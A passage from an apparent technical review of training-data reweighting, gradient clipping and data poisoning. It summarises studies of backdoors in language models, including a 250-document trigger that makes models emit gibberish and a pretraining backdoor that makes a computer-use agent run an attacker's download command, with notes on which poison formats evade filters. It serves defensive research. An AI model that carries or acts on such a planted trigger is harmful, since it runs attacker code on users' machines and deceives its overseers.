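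A short calculation suggests why. When an example has a large margin z, its logistic loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying this by 256 gives e^(−(z − 5.5)), which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is 5.5 smaller. That difference is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 1,000. In linear models that can separate the classes, the margins grow without limit, and the boundary ends up depending only on where the examples are.

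Removing an example differs from reducing its weight because no finite change in the margin is equivalent to a weight of zero. Byrd and Lipton found that leaving out part of a class changed the final predictions. In the earlier linear example with a wrong label, reducing the weight of the mislabeled training example only slows the movement of θ₂, whereas removing it stops the movement.

One reply is that models are trained for a limited time. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights affect how fast training converges for linearly separable data. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments by keeping the margins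 small. But the effect of a weight then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which makes the weight hard to interpret. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and also found that the effect fades.

Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, even in a test with 5% of the labels flipped. They did not test whether giving only the mislabelled examples a low weight would stop a network from memorising them, though the same reasoning suggests that this would only delay memorisation.

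### Rare examples and trusted examples

Small-loss selection can also discard rare but correct examples, which a model must fit to reach its best accuracy, according to Feldman's long-tail argument. Shen and Sanghavi's method and co-teaching both reconsider dropped examples, so these can be selected later. But the loss on a rare example falls only if the model learns something relevant from the examples it keeps. If no kept example resembles the rare one, it can stay excluded throughout training.

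A trusted set can protect rare examples if it includes some of them. Ren and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten fours from nines on data with 200 times as many nines as fours. With a balanced trusted set of ten images, the error rate rose by only about two percentage points.

Such a small set also means that each trusted image can strongly affect the weights. If the only trusted image of a rare kind has the wrong label, the method gives more weight to wrongly labelled examples of that kind and zero weight to correctly labelled ones. In the two-dimensional example, changing the trusted gradient's second entry from −0.1 to 0.1 was enough to raise the outlier's weight from zero to 0.77. The best defence is that a person can check a few dozen images much more carefully than a whole training set. In one test, accuracy was only two points lower with 15 trusted images than with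 larger sets, and it stopped improving beyond 100. However, a carefully checked small set may still be unrepresentative. With no wrong labels, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Reweighting in language-model pretraining

Language models rarely fit all their text during pretraining, so example weights may retain more of their effect. In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), weighting individual examples by their estimated influence on themselves outperformed training on random or filtered data on five data sets.

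More recent methods differ on whether high-loss examples should get more or less weight. *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives larger weights to examples with higher losses and reportedly improves convergence and overall performance. A garbled document would also have a high loss, so this method could give it a larger weight. *ToReMi* (2025) notes that high loss can indicate either difficult or noisy text, and tracks the average loss for each topic as well as the loss of single examples.

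*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) instead gives less weight to high-loss domains, such as general knowledge or mathematics. Its method, LARE, makes each domain's weight proportional to 1/√(average loss), so a domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight per token. The test runs used 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much knowledge text as mathematics, and differed only in how they weighted the loss.

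LARE ended up weighting mathematics roughly two to three times as heavily as knowledge text, and a fixed ratio of two did about as well. Any benefit over equal weights therefore seems to come mostly from emphasising mathematics rather than from adjusting the weights during training. LARE does avoid the trial runs needed to find a good fixed ratio.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) also adjusts domain weights, using a rule from the theory of protecting the worst-off group. The paper tests the rule by continuing the pretraining of Sheared-LLaMA, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and changing only how the domain weights are updated. It presents the results as a preliminary exploration.

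Domain weights offer little protection against individual bad examples, because a mislabelled or malicious document gets the same weight as every other document in its domain. LARE raises the weight of mathematics, so it also raises the weight of any bad documents in that domain.

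## Experiments with deliberate poisoning

A limit on influence that works against random label errors may fail against examples designed to do damage. To test this, researchers poison their own training data and compare models trained with and without a defence. They use both indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy, and targeted attacks, which aim to change the prediction for one particular input without changing the others.

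### Private training as a defence

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested per-example clipping most directly in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They used differentially private training but chose the clipping threshold C and the noise level for robustness instead of privacy. Some of their settings give no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the differential privacy bound for several poisoned examples doesn't explain the results.

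They expected clipping to help because they had measured longer gradients on poisoned examples than on clean ones. One measurement used a small network already trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. When they resumed training with a backdoor triggered by a white square, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones in the early epochs. The difference shrank as the network learnt the trigger, so clipping would have less to remove over time.

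The indiscriminate attacks targeted a logistic regression model that distinguished dresses from coats. It was trained on 10,800 clean images and up to 4,320 poisoned ones (29% of the total). Randomly flipped labels reduced its accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with C = 4, but adding noise made the drop larger again. The second attack, which Steinhardt and colleagues had optimised against linear models, reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with C = 2. Higher thresholds did not help either, and noise made little difference.

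The composition of the poison may explain this result. The optimised attack used 3,970 copies of one "coat" and 350 copies of two "dresses". Copies of an image have identical gradients, which add up fully even after clipping, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. Hong and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic, and a search for duplicates would probably expose it.

### One poisoned example

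The targeted attack, by Shafahi and colleagues, slightly alters a correctly labelled example so that a model trained on it gives the target the same label. Hong and colleagues trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs and then for 50 more with one poisoned example included. They tried many candidate examples for each target and counted the attack as successful if any of them caused the target to be misclassified at any epoch, which favours the attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets for a logistic regression on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, and on 50% for an image network on CIFAR-10.

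The table gives the success rate with clipping alone and with noise added. The noise level is the standard deviation as a multiple of C, and "accuracy lost" is relative to an undefended model.

| Data | Clipping only | Accuracy lost | Clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 9.3% (C = 0.1) | under 10% | 9.0% (C = 4, noise 0.01) | under 10% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.3% (C = 1) | 4% | 0% (C = 2, noise 0.8) | under 10% |
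| CIFAR-10 | 21.0% (C = 0.1) | 48% | 21.2% (C = 0.1, noise 0.4) | 15% |

Clipping provided most of the protection. Only the CIFAR-10 row keeps the clipping norm C fixed, and in that row adding noise did not change the attack's success rate. Noise did reduce the accuracy loss from 48% to 15%, which is surprising because noise usually lowers accuracy.

On Purchase-100, using clipping and noise only in the second stage, when the poisoned example was present, cut the success rate from 46.6% to 17.8%. Using them only in the first stage, before the poisoned example was introduced, cut it to 16.7%, even though nothing limited the poisoned gradient in the second stage. Some of the protection must therefore come from the kind of model that private training produces, rather than from the cap on the poisoned example's influence.

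### Several poisoned examples

Clipping protected much less against an attacker who could add several examples. On Purchase-100, with a logistic regression, the attack succeeded on more than 94% of targets at every clipping threshold that Hong and colleagues report. Lowering the threshold 80-fold, from C = 8 to C = 0.1, raised the average number of examples the attacker needed about fivefold, from 1.08 to 5.43.

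Noise stopped this attack but also made the models much less accurate. With C = 4 and a noise level of 0.4, the success rate fell to 7.1% and a successful attack took 27.5 examples on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network on the same data needed a noise level of 1.0 to bring the success rate to zero, and lost 61%. Hong and colleagues note that the noise stays the same size throughout training while clean gradients shrink. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous epoch, though this would give up the privacy guarantee.

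### Poison that passes outlier filters

Instead of limiting every example, a defender can try to remove the poison before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters of this kind. They remove examples that

- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from it along the line that connects the two class averages,
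- have a high loss under a model trained on all the data,
- fit poorly into the few directions that explain most of the variation, or
- lie far from their nearest neighbours.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Even with the defender's filters on the training data, adding 3% poisoned examples raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried did not get past the same filters, so a defence tested only against those attacks would have seemed effective.

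The new attacks succeeded because the poisoned examples were coordinated. The nearest-neighbour filter keeps a poisoned example that is far from all clean data if other poisoned examples are close to it. A few examples barely move a class average, so filters based on these averages are harder to evade this way, but the attacker can choose examples that stay within the filter's limits. The loss filter can miss poisoned examples that the model has already fitted, as in the SEVER experiments. Koh and colleagues prove that for common two-class linear models, an attack needs only two distinct examples, repeated many times, to be as effective as a more varied one.

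They also found that stronger regularisation, which keeps parameters small, can make a model more vulnerable. The model then fits the poisoned minority less well, so those examples continue to influence its parameters.

All these results are for linear classifiers and an unusually well-informed attacker. A real attacker might know less, though Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on the attacker knowing less.

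### Removing examples with isolated gradients

A filter that works during training can use gradients instead of inputs. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied targeted attacks on image classifiers in which each poisoned image differs only slightly from a clean one and keeps its correct label. They searched for the smallest set of poisoned images that made an attack succeed. About 8% of 500 poisoned images were enough when the network was trained from scratch, but about 90% were needed when only the last layer was trained on top of a fixed network.

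The effective poison images differed from clean images in their gradients. To change the prediction for the target, their gradients had to move away from those of their own class and towards the gradient that the target would have with the wrong label. Each poison image started from a different clean image and its gradient took a different path, so for part of the training its gradient resembled neither those of its own class nor those of the other poison images. The effective images did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so dropping examples by either criterion removed many clean images and left much of the effective poison in place. This is a problem for methods that trim the highest losses.

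The defence by Yang and colleagues repeatedly picks representative examples from each class so that every example's gradient is close to that of some representative. It then assigns each remaining example to the nearest representative and drops any representative that has no others assigned to it. They report that this made several leading attacks ineffective with a slight loss of accuracy, and that it ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence. They also prove that training on the large clusters that remain proceeds similarly to training on all the data.

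Like other outlier detectors, the method can drop rare but correct examples. It may also be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but all the attacks they name predate it. Poisoned images with similar gradients would not be isolated, so they could escape detection, much as clustered points passed the nearest-neighbour filter. Small changes to different images may not be enough to produce such a group, as the paper argues, but testing this would require an attack designed to produce one.

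Attackers have already adapted to gradient limits. According to Yang and colleagues, Veldanda and Garg showed in 2020 that poison designed with the defence in mind can defeat methods in the group that includes Hong and colleagues' clipping. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues published a targeted attack that worked against differentially private training. The table's low success rates for one poisoned example therefore apply only to the attack tested there, and a better attack might succeed more often.

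### 250 documents

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can inspect, and much of it comes from websites that strangers can edit. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents instead.

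Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

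The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at nearly the same stage of training in all the models.

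The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. These results are hard to express as a corruption fraction ε, because 90 poisoned examples are 9% of the smallest data set and 0.09% of the largest.

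Lowering the learning rate gives some idea of what smaller updates can achieve. With 1,000 examples, reducing the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, a factor of only 4.5. This is not a test of clipping, because a lower learning rate shrinks clean and poisoned updates alike. But it resembles the result for several poisoned examples on Purchase-100, where a much lower clipping threshold also made the attack moderately harder.

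### Spread-out poison

Souly and colleagues also examined how the arrangement of poisoned examples changes their effect. They resumed training Pythia, an openly documented language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and added examples that taught it to switch to German. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and did this at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

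The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues saw this increase only when batches contained many poisoned examples, which they do not expect in a realistic attack. They hypothesise that the attack requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and leave this for further study.

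Limits on the size of a step could produce the same pattern. Pythia's batches have 1,024 examples, so a batch with 50% poison has 512 poisoned examples and a batch with 10% has about 102. If the poison dominates the batch gradient in both cases, an optimiser such as Adam, whose step size depends little on the gradient's length, takes steps of similar size, and the additional 410 examples add little. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a cap on each step weakens concentrated poison and does little against poison scattered through the corpus, as poisoned documents from the web would be.

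### A backdoor that survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor more dangerous than simply producing gibberish survives the further training that developers give a language model before release. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, in three stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

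One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contains a particular company's name. The other was a string of rare symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. For each test prompt, Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses and counted a success if at least one contained the command. The table gives the success rate after all training, averaged over three seeds, with the range in brackets.

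| Parameters | File path | Rare symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

A single response from the largest model contained the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare symbols. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

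The clean training did not weaken the stronger backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never issued the command on the prompts without the trigger, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may not be due to the triggers alone. Prompts with the file path were requests to set something up, and the published example asks for a remote setup script. The rare symbols appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed requests to download or install anything. A command that downloads a program fits a setup request much better than it fits those tasks. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either kind of prompt, so the poison was necessary. However, Hu and colleagues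 report no results for poisoned models on the same setup requests without the file path.

The figures above are for documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. Documents that imitated conversations were less effective, with success rates of 3.2% and 0.0% in the largest model. A filter that looks for text in a chat format would therefore have caught the weaker version.

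### Two very different amounts of poison

At first sight, the two studies disagree about how much poison is needed.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Its training text | 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | about 500,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | about 420,000 | about 100 million |
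| Behaviour | Gibberish | One specific command |
| Time of measurement | During pretraining | After clean post-training |

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across three model sizes, and the backdoor never appeared. But their documents were only about 200 tokens long, an eighth the length of those used by Souly and colleagues. With 2,500 documents, which is closer to the same number of tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with rare symbols, compared with 0% without the trigger. The attack was still much weaker than that of Souly and colleagues, probably because the behaviour is more specific and has to survive further training.

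The runs with fewer poisoned documents used one seed each, and their results vary too much to show how the success rate depends on the number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare symbols, the success rate was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's rate was also higher than the 4.0% average for models of its size with ten times as many poisoned documents. It trained on a smaller amount of clean text, but chance may explain much of the difference.

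The studies also measure different kinds of scaling. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same text and the same poison, so the rise from 13.1% to 92.7% reflects model size alone. Souly and colleagues increased the model size and the amount of clean text together and found a roughly constant effect. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset the larger share of clean text. Neither study tested models as large as the largest current ones.

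The experiments also differ on whether later training removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia models on German questions with English answers, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas Hu and colleagues' clean training taught the agent to use commands without correcting what it had learnt about the trigger.

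### Why a cap on gradient length may not stop a backdoor

These results suggest a reason why clipping might fail against backdoors in language models, but none of the experiments tests this explanation.

Many small updates, each within the clipping limit, can add up to a backdoor. Suppose plain gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and per-example clipping at C = 1, and planting a backdoor requires moving the parameters by 1 unit in some direction. Each poisoned example can move the parameters by at most 0.001 per step, so 1,000 appearances can be enough. If the poisoned gradients have length 0.5, the backdoor takes 2,000 appearances, and lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change that number. In the main experiment of Hu and colleagues, an average batch contained about four poisoned documents, and training lasted about 122,000 steps.

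Small updates accumulate only if nothing reverses them. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so their gradients rarely oppose what the model learns about it. The trigger is like x₂ in the earlier linear example, where nine clean examples held θ₁ in place but had no effect on θ₂. The guarantees for stationary signals depend on a majority of clean examples, which here exists only on inputs without the trigger.

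Adam could weaken clipping further. In an extreme case, a parameter receives a gradient only from poisoned documents, at long intervals. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values Hu and colleagues used in pretraining, Adam's first step after a long pause is 0.1/√0.05, or about 0.45, times the learning rate. The gradient's length cancels out, so clipping has almost no effect on this step. Few parameters in a real network respond only to the poison, but the property that helps Adam learn rare words may also help it learn rare triggers.

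There are two reasons to doubt the argument. First, poisoned gradients may be unusually long. Hong and colleagues found long gradients early on, while the model was learning a backdoor, and the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues consist largely of random tokens, which no model can predict well. Per-example clipping might shorten those gradients considerably, though it would probably do less against poison in fluent prose. Second, clean data can weaken a backdoor indirectly by changing parameters that the backdoor shares with other behaviour. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with all the poison at the start, about 100,000 further clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

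A brief literature search found no experiment that tests per-example clipping against a backdoor in a large language model, though it may have missed one. Hu and colleagues used gradient clipping at a threshold of 1.0 in every stage, so their backdoors worked despite the kind of clipping that developers normally use. But they trained no model without clipping, so their results do not show whether it weakened the attack.
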